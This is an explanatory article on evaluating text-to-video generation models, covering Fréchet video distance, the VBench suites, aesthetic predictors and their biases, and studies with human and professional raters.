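# How to evaluate generative video models when there is no standard benchmark

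## What is being evaluated, and why is there no standard test?

A generative video model is a program that produces a short video from a written prompt, such as "a waiter pours coffee into a white cup while the camera circles the table". Meta and Google showed early systems in 2022, Runway opened one to the public in 2023, and by 2026 Google, ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou all had one on the market.

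*Video Generation Models*, a survey by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three settings by their input. In text-to-video, the model works from a prompt alone. In image-to-video, the user adds a picture, which typically becomes the first frame, and the model animates it. In video-to-video, the user supplies existing footage and an instruction ("make the cup blue"), and the model should make that change while keeping the layout and movement. Since 2025, several models have also generated sound with the video. A clip is one video generated from one prompt, and most clips last 5 to 15 seconds.

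Running the waiter prompt twice produces two different waiters. Most current models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a video remains. A number called the seed fixes the random starting point, so the same prompt with another seed gives another clip, perhaps with a younger waiter in a darker café. Li and colleagues describe the model formally as learning a probability distribution p(v | c) over videos v given a condition c, such as a prompt or a picture, with each run drawing one sample from it.

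A single clip is an unreliable basis for comparing models because a lucky random seed can make a weak model look strong. Researchers therefore use a prompt set, a fixed batch of prompts given to every model, and some also generate several clips per prompt.

### The four criteria

People who compare clips mostly look at four things, and the waiter can go wrong on each of them separately.

Aesthetic quality is how good the clip looks, including its composition, light, colour, sharpness and camera work. A clip can show the right waiter pouring the right coffee into the right cup and still look bad because the lighting is as flat as in security-camera footage.

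Physical plausibility means that objects and materials move and interact as they would in the real world. In a typical failure, coffee runs through the bottom of a cup and onto the tablecloth. In a subtler one, coffee keeps pouring into the cup but the level never rises.

Temporal consistency is whether people, objects and scenes keep their identity and form from frame to frame and from shot to shot. For example, a round cup with one handle might become a square mug by the time the camera reaches the far side of the table. Each frame may look fine on its own, so evaluators can't catch this failure from a single still.

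Prompt alignment, also called instruction following, is whether the clip shows what the prompt asked for. If the prompt asks for a waiter pouring coffee while the camera moves, a clip of a waiter pouring tea fails, even if it is attractive, stable and physically accurate. A clip with coffee also fails if the camera never moves.

The four criteria overlap. China cups do not turn square in the real world, so the square mug is arguably a failure of physics too. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark for video models, scores 16 dimensions in four groups that roughly match the four criteria. It puts subject consistency under "motion and stability" but object permanence (whether the cup is still there after the waiter's arm has passed in front of it) under "logic and physics". Another team could reasonably do the reverse. Li and colleagues also list safety as an objective,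 which is separate from the quality of a clip. According to *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), some researchers ask people to rate clips on a single "overall preference", while others ask about more than ten separate qualities.

### Many benchmarks, none accepted

A benchmark is a set of prompts or other test cases with a fixed method for scoring the models' outputs. Li and colleagues list 28 benchmarks relevant to video generation, and their table includes none of the following eight, all from 2026.

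*UniVBench* (2026), which appeared in February, aims to cover several video tasks in one evaluation. *VGA-Bench* (2026) followed in April with a finer breakdown of aesthetic quality. *WORLDJEN* and Yang et al.'s *EvalVerse* (2026), a test of professional cinematic video, appeared in May. *V2V-Bench* (2026), in June, covers the editing of existing footage, and *StreamAV-Bench* (2026), in August, covers video that a model streams together with sound. *VTR-Bench* (2026), in October, tests whether text inside a clip, such as a shop sign, is correct, and *MSBench* (2026), in November, tests clips made of several shots. This list is surely incomplete.

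New tests for generative video models appear every month or two, but few come into general use. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of AI models from India, described "standardized, widely adopted benchmarks" for image and video generation as "comparatively scarce, worldwide".

Specialists acknowledge that there is no standard test for video models. Inbasekar and colleagues call the evaluation of these models "an open problem" in their first sentence. CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, included two workshops on the subject in June 2026. *The Second Workshop on Evaluation for Generative Foundation Models* (2026) says that evaluation "has struggled to keep pace". *The First Workshop on Video Generative Models* (2026) calls for standardized protocols, including shared data splits, which suggests that the field does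 not yet have them.

### Why no test has settled

The main obstacle is that a prompt has many good answers and no single correct one. A prompt for a waiter pouring coffee could produce endless good clips, with different cafés, faces and camera heights. Older measures from image compression compare a picture with an original, pixel by pixel or patch by patch. If the original were a clip of one real waiter, an excellent generated clip would lose points because its wallpaper differed. Inbasekar and colleagues point out that a blurry clip can also score well if its pixels are close to the original's. Fréchet video distance compares a batch of generated clips with a batch of real ones, so it needs no matching original, but it measures resemblance to real footage and not whether anyone poured coffee.

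That leaves human judgment, which varies from person to person. Inbasekar and colleagues had seven people choose between pairs of clips made from the same prompt. The six models ranged from a small open one to one of Google's commercial systems, so many of the choices should have been easy. Yet any two raters agreed only 66.9% of the time on average, where choosing at random would give about 50%. Some of that disagreement is carelessness, but some must come from raters caring about different things, such as the light or the cup.

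The criteria also conflict. A cup is easiest to keep the same shape for ten seconds if nothing happens to it, and *FrontierVideo* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that produce films, notes that low-motion videos can still get high consistency scores. Li and colleagues collected published results on VBench, a widely used suite of automatic scores. In these results, the systems MotionAgent and MoGAN scored almost the same for smoothness of motion (98.9 and 98.6) but very differently for amount of motion (16.7 and 96.0). The figures come from separate papers and different underlying models, so the exact gap means little, but the smoothness scores alone would not have shown any real difference between the systems.

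The conflict gets worse when developers train models to improve the score. Li and colleagues report that training objectives which strongly penalise inconsistency can lead models to produce overly static videos. A standard consistency test would encourage this. Adding a motion score could balance it, but someone would then have to decide how much inconsistency to accept in exchange for more motion. A company advertising coffee and a director cutting an action scene would decide differently, so neither's choice should be built into a universal standard.

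The qualities worth testing also change as models improve. *VBench-2.0* (March 2025), the successor to VBench, described many of the qualities that the original suite measured as "approaching saturation". A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models score close to the maximum, so its scores no longer separate them. Appearance, smoothness and how well videos followed simple prompts had reached or were nearing that point. In 2026, the organisers of CVPR's workshop on generative models complained that, across the field, "benchmarks saturate faster than they can be replaced."

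Saturation is at least visible in the numbers. New abilities are harder, because an old test simply has no place for them. Take them one at a time with the waiter:

- With sound, the noise of pouring has to start when the coffee does and stop when it stops. *StreamAV-Bench* names ten earlier benchmarks and describes them as overlooking sound. Tests of sound do exist (the table by Li and colleagues has at least three), but they stand apart from the tests of the picture.
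- With longer clips, the camera may come full circle, and the wall that left the frame at second 3 has to return unchanged at second 14. Google announced 15-second generation in a single pass on 5 November 2026, in Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had reached 30 seconds in July.
- With several shots, a cut to a close-up must show the same cup. *MSBench* has 300 test scripts for this. It leaves out sound and reference pictures, which some recent systems already accept.
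- With editing, the model must turn the cup blue and leave the waiter alone. *V2V-Bench* found larger gaps between models on its six editing-specific measures than on general video-quality measures, which suggests that a general test stretched to cover editing would miss much of the difference. *UniVBench* found existing editing benchmarks limited to single shots.

Each new ability gets a new test, and each new test leaves out some other ability. A benchmark that covered every ability in November 2026 would be large, expensive and probably out of date by the following summer.

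By the count of Inbasekar and colleagues, a full VBench run takes 6,230 clips per model. At eight seconds each, that is nearly fourteen hours of footage that researchers must pay to generate before they can score it, so those on a budget have a reason to run only part of the benchmark. Li and colleagues warn that papers reporting results under the same benchmark name may use different prompt sets, sub-scores or subsets, and they decline to read their own collected tables as a ranking.

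Many of the strongest models are commercial, and outsiders can reach them only through an interface on the company's servers. The company can replace the model behind that interface without telling anyone. Inbasekar and colleagues generated clips from five of the six models they tested through such a service in March 2026 and noted that its endpoints "may be updated silently". They published all the clips in response, so other people can check the scoring, but nobody can be sure that the same prompt sent to the same address today reaches the same model. A result for a commercial model therefore applies to the model as it was on the date of testing.

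Scoring has the same weakness when it depends on a closed commercial model, because the company could update or retire the model at any time, and nobody could then reproduce the earlier scores. *MSBench* therefore uses a model with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B, as its judge.

### Three ways of judging a clip

Without a standard test, people rely on automatic scores, human votes, and VLM judges. Automatic scores are numbers that software computes from a clip, such as how closely the cup in one frame resembles the cup in the next. Human votes come from people who watch two clips made from the same prompt and pick the better one. Platforms called arenas collect large numbers of these votes without telling voters which model made each clip, then publish a ranking based on them. A VLM judge is a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Researchers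 ask it to score or compare clips in place of a person.

In practice, evaluators combine automatic metrics with human judgment. Li and colleagues report that they usually screen large numbers of clips with software and use people for the final comparison. Meta's developers relied on pairwise human votes for their Movie Gen model because, according to *FrontierVideo*, the available automatic metrics were unreliable. Shi and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard because automatic metrics correlate only weakly with how people perceive video.

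Human evaluation is a gold standard, but it has no fixed procedure. Shi and colleagues also report that the number of prompts in human studies varies by orders of magnitude, that researchers mostly recruit the raters themselves, and that many papers omit the number of raters.

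## What do the automatic scores compute, and why did none become the standard?

*On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) notes that human raters remain the better judges, but automatic scores are easier to apply at scale. The two automatic approaches that have come closest to general use are Fréchet video distance (FVD), which reduces a batch of clips to one number, and the VBench suites, which score each model separately on many qualities.

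### Fréchet video distance, step by step

*Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner et al., 2018) proposed FVD because the field lacked a measure that accounted for visual quality, coherence over time and variety of output.

1. Collect a batch of real clips and a batch of generated ones, often 2,048 of each, and run them all through I3D, a video network. Its developers trained I3D to recognise human actions, such as playing the saxophone, and it outputs one number for each of 400 actions. These numbers are the clip's features, so each clip becomes a point in a space with 400 dimensions.
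2. Fit a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to the real points, and another to the generated points. Each Gaussian has a mean m (the average point) and a covariance matrix S (a table of how much each feature varies, and how the features vary together).
3. Compute the distance between the two Gaussians, where 1 stands for the real clips and 2 for the generated ones:

FVD = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(S₁ + S₂ − 2(S₁S₂)^½)

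Here "tr" is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance counts as better.

Suppose each clip has a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real clips, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 across the generated clips. In one dimension the covariance is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, so the variances are 1 and 4. The means contribute (0 − 1)² = 1 and the variances contribute 1 + 4 − 2√(1 × 4) = 1, so the distance is 2.

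Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, interpret the same number differently, as the smallest average squared distance the real points must move to match the distribution of the generated ones. In the example, the plan with the smallest average moves a real clip with feature value x to 1 + 2x, a change of 1 + x. The average of (1 + x)² over the real clips is again 2.

FVD also penalises a lack of variety, because it compares the spread of the clips as well as their mean. If the generated clips had the right mean, 0, but were all identical, their standard deviation would be 0 and the distance would still be 1. A model that always produces the same waiter in the same café therefore gets a worse score, even if the clip itself is flawless.

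FVD values have no fixed scale. Ge and colleagues applied the same distortions to several collections of real video and measured the FVD between each distorted collection and its original. It was 1,460 for UCF-101, a set of human-action clips, and 211 for time-lapse footage of skies, which is unlike anything in I3D's training data. An FVD of 300 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference footage. Even with the same footage, results from different papers may not be comparable, because the score is sensitive to details as small as image-compression settings, according to *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022).

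### Why flicker barely counts

The best-known complaint about FVD is that it depends too much on how single frames look and too little on how they follow one another. Ge and colleagues tested this by damaging real videos in two ways. They warped or blurred every frame of a clip identically in one set, and drew new random settings for each frame in the other, so that the picture also wobbled. They used FID, the still-image metric that FVD extends, to check that the frames in both sets looked about equally bad, and the scores agreed to within about 1%.

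A good video measure should score the wobbling set much worse than the steady one. FVD rose by 36% on the skies, but by only 14% to 18% on four of the six datasets and by less than 4% on a set of faces. In one demonstration, the wobbling clips had slightly milder warping and scored better than the steady ones (310.52 against 317.10), although most people would choose the steady ones.

They then removed all motion. For each of several video generators they produced 16,384 clips, replaced every clip with its own first frame repeated 16 times, and used an optimiser to pick the 2,048 stills that gave the lowest FVD. This selection alone cut the score by 32% to 55%. For DIGAN, an older generator trained on the sky footage, the selected stills scored 115.55, better than the 157.13 for the model's ordinary moving clips.

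The likely cause is that I3D was trained to classify actions, which a network can often do without using the movement. "Playing saxophone" is the only category in I3D's training data that contains a saxophone, so recognizing the instrument is enough to classify the video, and the features may contain little information about the musician's hands.

### Repairs to FVD

Ge and colleagues kept the FVD formula but replaced the I3D network with VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of unlabelled video, without a list of actions. Warping that changed from frame to frame raised FVD about five times as much with VideoMAE-v2 features as with I3D features. On frozen clips, the optimiser could improve FVD by at most 13% when the features came from a version of VideoMAE-v2 fine-tuned on motion-heavy video.

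Changing the feature extractor can reverse FVD's ranking of two models. Ge and colleagues reproduced a variant of the generator StyleGAN-V whose 128-frame sky videos collapse into repeated patterns. With I3D features, the collapsed variant scored better than the original (172.71 versus 190.82, where lower is better). With features from the motion-tuned VideoMAE-v2, it scored much worse (616.74 versus 332.80), which matches what viewers see.

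Lee and Kim found where the difference arises by splitting the Fréchet distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space, which add up to the total. In a made-up case with two unrelated features, one that responds to appearance might contribute 2.0 and one that responds to flicker 0.1. The total of 2.1 would hardly change if the flicker doubled. On the wobbling clips, directions linked to appearance contributed more of the distance than those linked to flicker when the features came from I3D, and less when they came from VideoMAE-v2.

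Lee and Kim's results on still images point to a problem that a better network may not fix. When they gave the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 more steps to remove noise, its pictures scored better on ImageReward, which scores single images, but worse on FID. Two-thirds of the worsening in FID lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. The generated images were simpler than the reference photographs, and more steps made them simpler still. The same kind of direction accounted for the largest share of the distance when Lee and Kim switched to DINOv2, a different image network. A Fréchet distance measures difference from the reference set, and a different picture is not necessarily worse. A video model could likewise score worse for framing its waiter more cleanly than the reference footage does.

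Other researchers have replaced the comparison of Gaussians with kernel statistics, which do not assume a bell curve, or have corrected for bias in the estimate. Lee and Kim object that these alternatives still produce a single number, which does not show where the real and generated clips differ. None has displaced the Fréchet distance, which Lee and Kim still described in October 2026 as a de facto standard for generative models.

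FVD's standing comes mostly from model development, where it is easier to defend because a developer comparing two versions of one model can hold the reference footage and settings fixed. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* found FVD most useful for this kind of comparison, but "essentially blind" to unrealistic repetition over longer stretches. FVD suits comparisons of commercial models much less well. The calculation needs clips shrunk to a small square, such as 224 by 224 pixels, which throws away much of what a buyer pays for in a widescreen, high-resolution clip. It also can't score a single clip.

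### VBench: 16 scores in place of one

A single distance gives a developer little to act on. *VBench* argues that existing metrics do not fully match human perception and that an evaluation should provide insights for later work, and its extended version, *VBench++* (2024), repeats both points. The benchmark therefore splits video quality into 16 dimensions, each with its own prompts and scoring method. Some concern the picture itself, such as whether the subject keeps its identity, whether motion is smooth and whether the image flickers. Others concern the match with the prompt, such as whether objects have the spatial relationship it describes.

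Small specialised programs do most of the scoring. The image networks DINO and CLIP turn frames into features, and software compares those features to check whether the subject and background stay the same. RAFT estimates how things move between frames, and a learned predictor rates how attractive the frames are.

*VBench-2.0* responded to VBench's saturation. It distinguishes "superficial faithfulness", meaning that a clip looks convincing, from "intrinsic faithfulness", meaning that it also respects physics, anatomy and common sense. It tests for the second kind, with 18 dimensions in five areas and about 70 prompts per dimension.

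| Area | Dimensions | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Human fidelity | Anatomy, clothing, identity | Detectors trained on 150,000 real and generated frames flag deformed hands, faces and bodies |
| Creativity | Diversity, composition | Software measures how much 20 clips from one prompt differ in style and content |
| Controllability | Changes of position, changes of attribute, order of motions, human interaction, landscapes, plots, camera motion | Does the river turn from blue to brown, as the prompt asks? |
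| Physics | Mechanics, heat, materials, consistency from several viewpoints | Does dry ice stay solid at −90°C? |
| Commonsense | Plausible consequences of motion, stable number of objects | Is there less food after the bite? |

Many of these tests use a VLM in one of two ways. When the result depends on one visible fact, the VLM answers several yes-or-no questions about the clip. For the river, the questions are whether the water is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether the colour changes at all. Plots and human interactions are harder to capture in such questions, so the VLM describes the clip and a text-only language model checks whether the description matches the prompt or another reference text.

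When the suite appeared, its developers tested Sora, Kling 1.6, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX-1.5 and found that the models had room for improvement. The best score on complex plots was 12.42%, and the models failed about 80% of the time on simple instructions to change an object's position or colour.

### How the suites check themselves against people

Both suites include human preferences collected separately for each dimension. *VBench-2.0* compares these with its automatic scores at the level of whole models. Annotators compare clips on one quality, such as anatomy, and a model's win ratio is the share of its comparisons that it won. The paper then computes a second win ratio from the automatic scores and checks whether the two ratios rank the models in the same order. It reports close agreement in all 18 dimensions.

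This evidence is useful but limited, because it covers only four models. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a score unrelated to quality would match the human ranking exactly about once in 24 tries. Agreement on the ranking of models also doesn't show that a score can pick the better of two clips. Checking each dimension separately doesn't show that any combination of them tracks what people prefer overall.

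### From many scores to one

Inbasekar and colleagues, who built the rival benchmark WorldJen, describe how VBench calculates its combined quality score. Each raw score s is rescaled to (s − min) / (max − min), with fixed bounds for each dimension, and the combined score is a weighted average of the results. Dynamic degree, which measures how much motion a clip contains, has weight 0.5, and every other dimension has weight 1.

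Motion smoothness and subject consistency have equal weights, but one raw point of smoothness moves the total almost three times as far as one raw point of subject consistency. Each score is divided by the span between its bounds, so a narrower span magnifies differences. Users have to open the file of constants to see these bounds. They are 0.706 and 0.998 for smoothness, a span of 0.292, and 0.146 and 1.0 for subject consistency, a span of 0.854.

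*VBench-2.0* reports 18 scores for each model, grouped into five areas, and the models' ranking depends on how those scores are combined. A plain average gives Kling 53.0, HunyuanVideo 49.0, Sora 48.7 and CogVideoX 48.5. But controllability has seven dimensions and creativity only two, so a plain average counts controllability three and a half times as heavily. If each area counts equally, Kling has 57.4, Sora 56.4, HunyuanVideo 53.5 and CogVideoX 52.4. Sora moves from third place to second, and its distance from the leader falls from more than four points to about one.

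The models' order varies even more from one dimension to the next. CogVideoX leads on seven of the 18, Kling on five, Sora on four and HunyuanVideo on two. CogVideoX has the best scores for mechanics, heat and materials and by far the worst for anatomy. Sora has the best scores for clothing and identity and the worst for mechanics and heat. Some of these differences may come from the settings, since Sora's videos were 5 seconds long at 480p and Kling's were 10 seconds long at 720p.

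Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined how far such averages can be relied on, using ten public leaderboards, including VBench's. As of 15 August 2025, the VBench leaderboard listed 68 models certified by the VBench team. Oh compared all 190 pairs among the top 20 by average score. For each pair, Oh checked whether the gap in average score was more than negligible compared with its variation across dimensions, whether the higher-ranked model won on more than 60% of the dimensions, and whether it kept its lead whichever fifth of the dimensions was removed.

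In 53.68% of the pairs, the answer to at least one question was no. The lead was most often fragile in the third sense, with 47% of pairs losing it when three or fewer well-chosen dimensions out of 16 were dropped. First and second place were 0.0113 apart. Failure rates on the ten leaderboards ranged from 39% to 75%, so VBench is not unusual. Averages over unlike things tend to be fragile in these ways, and a ranking based on one is weak evidence that a video model is better than the one ranked just below it.

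### What happened when outsiders used VBench

A benchmark's developers choose its prompts and models, so tests by others carry extra weight. In March 2026, Inbasekar and colleagues ran VBench on six models with 50 of their own prompts and compared the scores with votes from seven human raters. Only six of VBench's 16 dimensions accept clips made from outside prompts. The team added the human anatomy dimension from *VBench-2.0*, whose mechanics, heat and materials tests do not accept such clips either.

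Their text describes severe saturation, in which three consistency scores are near 0.97 to 0.99 and the models differ by under three percentage points on most dimensions. In their table, however, only motion smoothness is that high, at 0.969 to 0.987. Background consistency runs from 0.911 to 0.929 and subject consistency from 0.853 to 0.884. The models differ by only two or three points on each of these three dimensions, but by 8 to 14 on the other four.

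The narrow spans are still a problem. Veo 3.1 Fast, the raters' favourite of the six models, and Wan 2.1 1.3B, a small open model they ranked clearly last, differ by only 0.007 on subject consistency. Inbasekar and colleagues attribute part of this to resolution, because VBench's tools shrink each frame to 224 by 224 pixels, a size at which small distortions disappear. Dynamic degree scores are more spread out, but they don't match the raters' ranking. Veo scores lowest of the six, while LTX-2, which the raters ranked fourth, scores a perfect 1.000.

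The combined score put 11 of the 15 possible pairs of models in the same order as the human votes, where guessing would get 7.5 on average. Two of the four errors involve models that the raters could not reliably separate, so they are weak evidence against VBench. In the other two, which are more serious, the combined score ranked Kling v2.6 Pro, the raters' second choice, below Wan v2.2 and Hunyuan v1.5, which the votes placed in a lower tier. WorldJen itself got all 15 pairs right, but its developers had an interest in that result, and six models are too few to settle the matter. The comparison is a reason for caution about using VBench on unfamiliar prompts, but it is not a good measure of how inaccurate VBench is.

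Inbasekar and colleagues also criticise the yes-or-no questions in *VBench-2.0*. They argue that a VLM tends to answer yes unless the failure is glaring, so scores cluster near the top. The clothing scores, which run from 83% to 98%, fit this explanation, but the complex-plot scores don't, since all four models in the original test scored between 10% and 13%.

*Knowledge-Intensive Video Generation* (Wang and Chen, 2026) tests automatic scores differently, using videos meant to convey information. Wang and Chen gave nine models requests such as how to set up cellular service on a Google Pixel 10, aiming for videos of about a minute. One clip looked convincing but demonstrated a physical SIM card, when the correct setup was in software. For each of 108 pairs of videos, one annotator chose the more factual video and the more helpful one. Wang and Chen then checked how often scores on six dimensions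 of VBench-Long, the version of VBench for longer videos, agreed with the annotators' choices.

| Score | Agreement on factuality | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 56.5% | 52.8% |
| Background consistency | 51.9% | 52.8% |
| Aesthetic quality | 44.4% | 52.8% |
| Subject consistency | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Motion smoothness | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Imaging quality | 38.9% | 38.0% |
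| Overall visual quality | 48.1% | 47.2% |

Random guessing on 108 pairs would usually score between 41% and 59%, so even the best dimension, at 56.5%, is indistinguishable from chance. Imaging quality and motion smoothness fall slightly below that range, which suggests that the smoother, cleaner video was more often the wrong one. Models built for long videos showed a similar pattern, with some of the highest visual scores and the lowest factuality scores. The two metrics that Wang and Chen designed for the task agreed with the annotators about 70% of the time.

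VBench-Long has no dimension for facts, so it would be unfair to fault it for not measuring them. But a standard test would have to work for people who want instructional videos as well as for people who want attractive ones, and these scores don't.

### The case for keeping the scores apart

Much of this criticism has a good answer. The VBench suites were built to describe models, and averaging the scores removes most of the description's value. HunyuanVideo, Sora and CogVideoX are within half a point of one another on the plain average above, but CogVideoX scores 59.72% on anatomy, against more than 86% for the other two, and about 20 points higher than either on materials. Someone making fashion clips and someone simulating melting ice should not pick the same model, and only the separate scores show that.

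*VBench-2.0* also argues that overall impressions mislead. Viewers react first to how smooth and attractive a clip is, so they often think the model that made it is better, even when the plot or the physics is wrong. If so, when a detailed score disagrees with a quick human vote, the vote is sometimes wrong.

That defence works for the developers' purpose of finding where a model is weak, but it also implies that neither suite settles which model is best. The developers recommend using VBench and *VBench-2.0* together, which produces 34 scores per model and leaves the user to decide how much each one matters.

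## How is aesthetic quality judged?

Two of VBench's 16 scores measure how good the picture is. Imaging quality is the technical score, which drops when a clip has noise, blur, bad exposure or the blocky smears that heavy compression leaves. Aesthetic quality covers choices about composition, light, colour and camera work. The waiter clip can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the picture may be sharp and clean but show him dead centre under a flat ceiling lamp.

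Technical and aesthetic quality overlap. Directors add film grain, a form of noise, on purpose, and a shallow depth of field keeps the subject in focus while blurring most of the frame. Software that penalises all blur will therefore penalise some good photography. *VGA-Bench* puts clarity, noise and overexposure under "basic quality" and depth of field under aesthetics, so its raters can treat a blurred background as a fault or a virtue, depending on the shot.

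### How a learned predictor scores a clip

VBench takes its aesthetic-quality and imaging-quality scores from networks trained on people's ratings of still images. *Stable Cinemetrics* (Chatterjee, Entezari et al., 2025) lists the LAION aesthetic predictor among VBench's tools, and *VGA-Bench* names MUSIQ, which produces the imaging-quality score.

To build such a predictor, developers first collect many thousands of pictures that people have rated, say from 1 to 10. An existing image network then turns each picture into features, x₁ to xₙ. LAION's predictor uses CLIP, which its developers trained to match pictures with captions. Finally, a much smaller model learns to predict the rating from the features. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum:

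score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the scores are as close as possible to the ratings people gave. Suppose there were only two features, soft light and clutter, with weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of 4. A café frame with values of 0.8 for soft light and 0.5 for clutter would score 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 + 4 = 5.4. Real features don't have such clear meanings, so the score doesn't explain why a frame rated high or low. MUSIQ is a larger network that takes the image itself as input, but it was also trained on human ratings of still images.

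The software scores each frame of a clip separately and reports the mean. A clip with three frames scored 5.4, 5.8 and 6.2 gets a score of 5.8.

### Whose taste the LAION predictor learned

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets and models. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how LAION's founder, the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor on his own. He chose the simple design "just from visual inspection", and also relied on his own taste to decide how much weight to give each set of training pictures.

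About 60% of the 428,632 training pictures came from an English-language photography contest site and had about 210 ratings each. Most of the rest were AI-generated pictures that 294 enthusiasts had rated, usually one person per picture. The 50 most active enthusiasts supplied 87.4% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining 6%, which were logos.

The contest ratings also meant something different from the others. Photographers voted on how good a picture was for a theme, such as skyscapes, and gave lower marks overall in contests on unpleasant themes such as fear. The predictor treated these marks as absolute. It also learned only each picture's average mark, which hides disagreement, and the pictures that divide voters most tend to be unconventional.

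Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for a high-quality image, and none of those came from the Egyptian, Islamic, Greek and Roman, or African, Oceanian and ancient American collections. They interpret this as a bias toward Western art, with Japanese woodblock prints as the exception. But much of the effect may come from the type of object, since those collections hold many vessels and carvings. Only one of 37,709 images from the museum's department of European sculpture and decorative arts reached the threshold, and Taylor and colleagues also suggest that the predictor gives higher scores to flat, figurative art.

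The results on WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western art, are clearer evidence that the predictor favors some styles over others. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, but to only one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. A video model would probably score lower for generating a good cubist scene.

Taylor and colleagues also found that pictures whose captions mention women were more likely to pass the threshold, and those whose captions mention men were less likely. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups of pictures differ in many other ways. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four scorers including LAION's, argues that no earlier audit had separated the effect of an attribute like gender from the effect of composition within a single image.

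Developers have used the LAION predictor to choose training pictures, including those for the earliest versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. If an evaluator uses the same predictor to grade a model trained this way, part of a high score may only result from that filtering.

### What a mean over frames cannot register

The aesthetic score is an average over frames, so shuffling the frames of the waiter clip or playing it backwards would not change it. The score therefore doesn't measure pacing, the camera's path or the placement of cuts. VBench measures the smoothness of motion separately, but a smooth camera move can still be wrong for the scene.

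Professional editors care a great deal about what the mean leaves out. In a study of AI-made adverts, Law, Li and Narechania (2026), in *How Do Professional Editors Evaluate the Editing Quality of AI-Generated Cinematic Video Ads?*, generated 70 adverts for 35 real brands and asked six editors what worked, what failed and what they would change. They sorted the answers into six dimensions:

- how the story develops
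- the sound, and how well it fits the pictures
- the composition of the image and any graphics in it
- whether each shot follows smoothly from the one before
- whether the advert has a clear message and suits the brand
- rhythm and pace

Only the composition of the image and its graphics are mainly a matter of single frames.

Software can check some aspects of aesthetic quality, such as editing. *PersonaShot* (2026), a benchmark for clips with several shots, uses a cut detector to find where each shot begins and a captioning model to describe the shots in film terms. A second model then judges whether the sequence follows editing conventions, such as the 180-degree rule, which keeps the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two people. If a waiter faces right while talking to a customer, he should still face right after a cut. Other checks compare the density of cuts with the pace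 of the story and test whether characters look in the right direction from shot to shot. A clip can follow all these rules and still be dull, but a viewer can point to a specific breach, which a single numerical score doesn't identify.

### VGA-Bench: ten aesthetic scores in place of one

*VGA-Bench* criticises VBench for reducing aesthetics to a single score and for relying on outside networks. It evaluates aesthetics on ten dimensions: an overall score, composition, shot size, lighting, visual tone, colour, depth of field, expression, costume and makeup. Eleven tags describe the look without judging it, such as whether the light is hard or soft and where it comes from. Another 31 dimensions cover realism, agreement with the prompt and basic quality.

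The developers wrote 1,016 prompts and generated more than 60,000 clips with 12 models. Film and video professionals rated a set of examples, which paid raters used as a guide. The professionals checked samples of the raters' work and sent back whole batches when they found errors. Three people scored each aesthetic dimension of a clip from 0 to 10, but only if the prompt mentioned that dimension. For example, a clip got a composition score only if its prompt asked for a particular composition.

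The developers then trained three networks to replace the raters. For aesthetics, they started with a network already trained on ratings of real, professionally shot video and trained it further on 1,300 generated clips. On 400 other clips, it placed the overall score in the correct band out of five 76.9% of the time. Its accuracy on single dimensions ranged from 67.9% for visual tone to 77.4% for costume. How good these results are depends on how the clips were distributed across the bands. If three-quarters of them fell into one band, a program that always chose that band would do nearly as well.

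Sora 2 came first with an overall aesthetic score of 0.50 out of 1, followed by Wan 2.1 (0.46) and HunyuanVideo (0.45). Stable Video Diffusion came last with 0.20. Sora 2 came last on the tags, which a tagging network uses to check whether each clip has the look its prompt asked for. The tag scores look unreliable, however, so this may not mean that Sora 2 ignores instructions about lighting. Five older models have identical scores on five different tags, such as 0.47 for the number of light sources and 0.35 for contrast. This would be unlikely unless the network was giving nearly the same answer for every clip.

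The developers had 40 lay people rank the 12 models' clips for five prompts by how well they reflected the beauty described in the text. The raters' first choice matched the one in the network's aesthetic ranking only 10% of the time, and a random pick would match about 8% of the time. Agreement on the top three was 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. The network can apparently tell the stronger group of models from the weaker one, but its choice of the best model is unreliable.

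### Testing film craft with professionals

Chatterjee and colleagues instead test whether a model can carry out a film-maker's decisions. They worked with cinematographers, screenwriters and a visual-effects artist to break a shot down into 76 controls in four groups: setup (what is in the frame), events, lighting and camera. Each of their 2,089 prompts specifies some of these controls, and each specified control gets its own question. For a prompt about a fireplace in tight close-up, one question is about the framing and another is about the flicker of the light.

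Eighty-four film professionals, with an average of 6.5 years in the business, scored about 20,000 clips from 13 models on a scale from 1 to 5. The models did worst on events and camera and best on setup. They handled sunlight better than fluorescent or tungsten light, and had trouble with the Dutch angle, a deliberately tilted shot. Scores generally fell when a prompt specified setup, events, lighting and camera together, as a director would, and fell most for camera.

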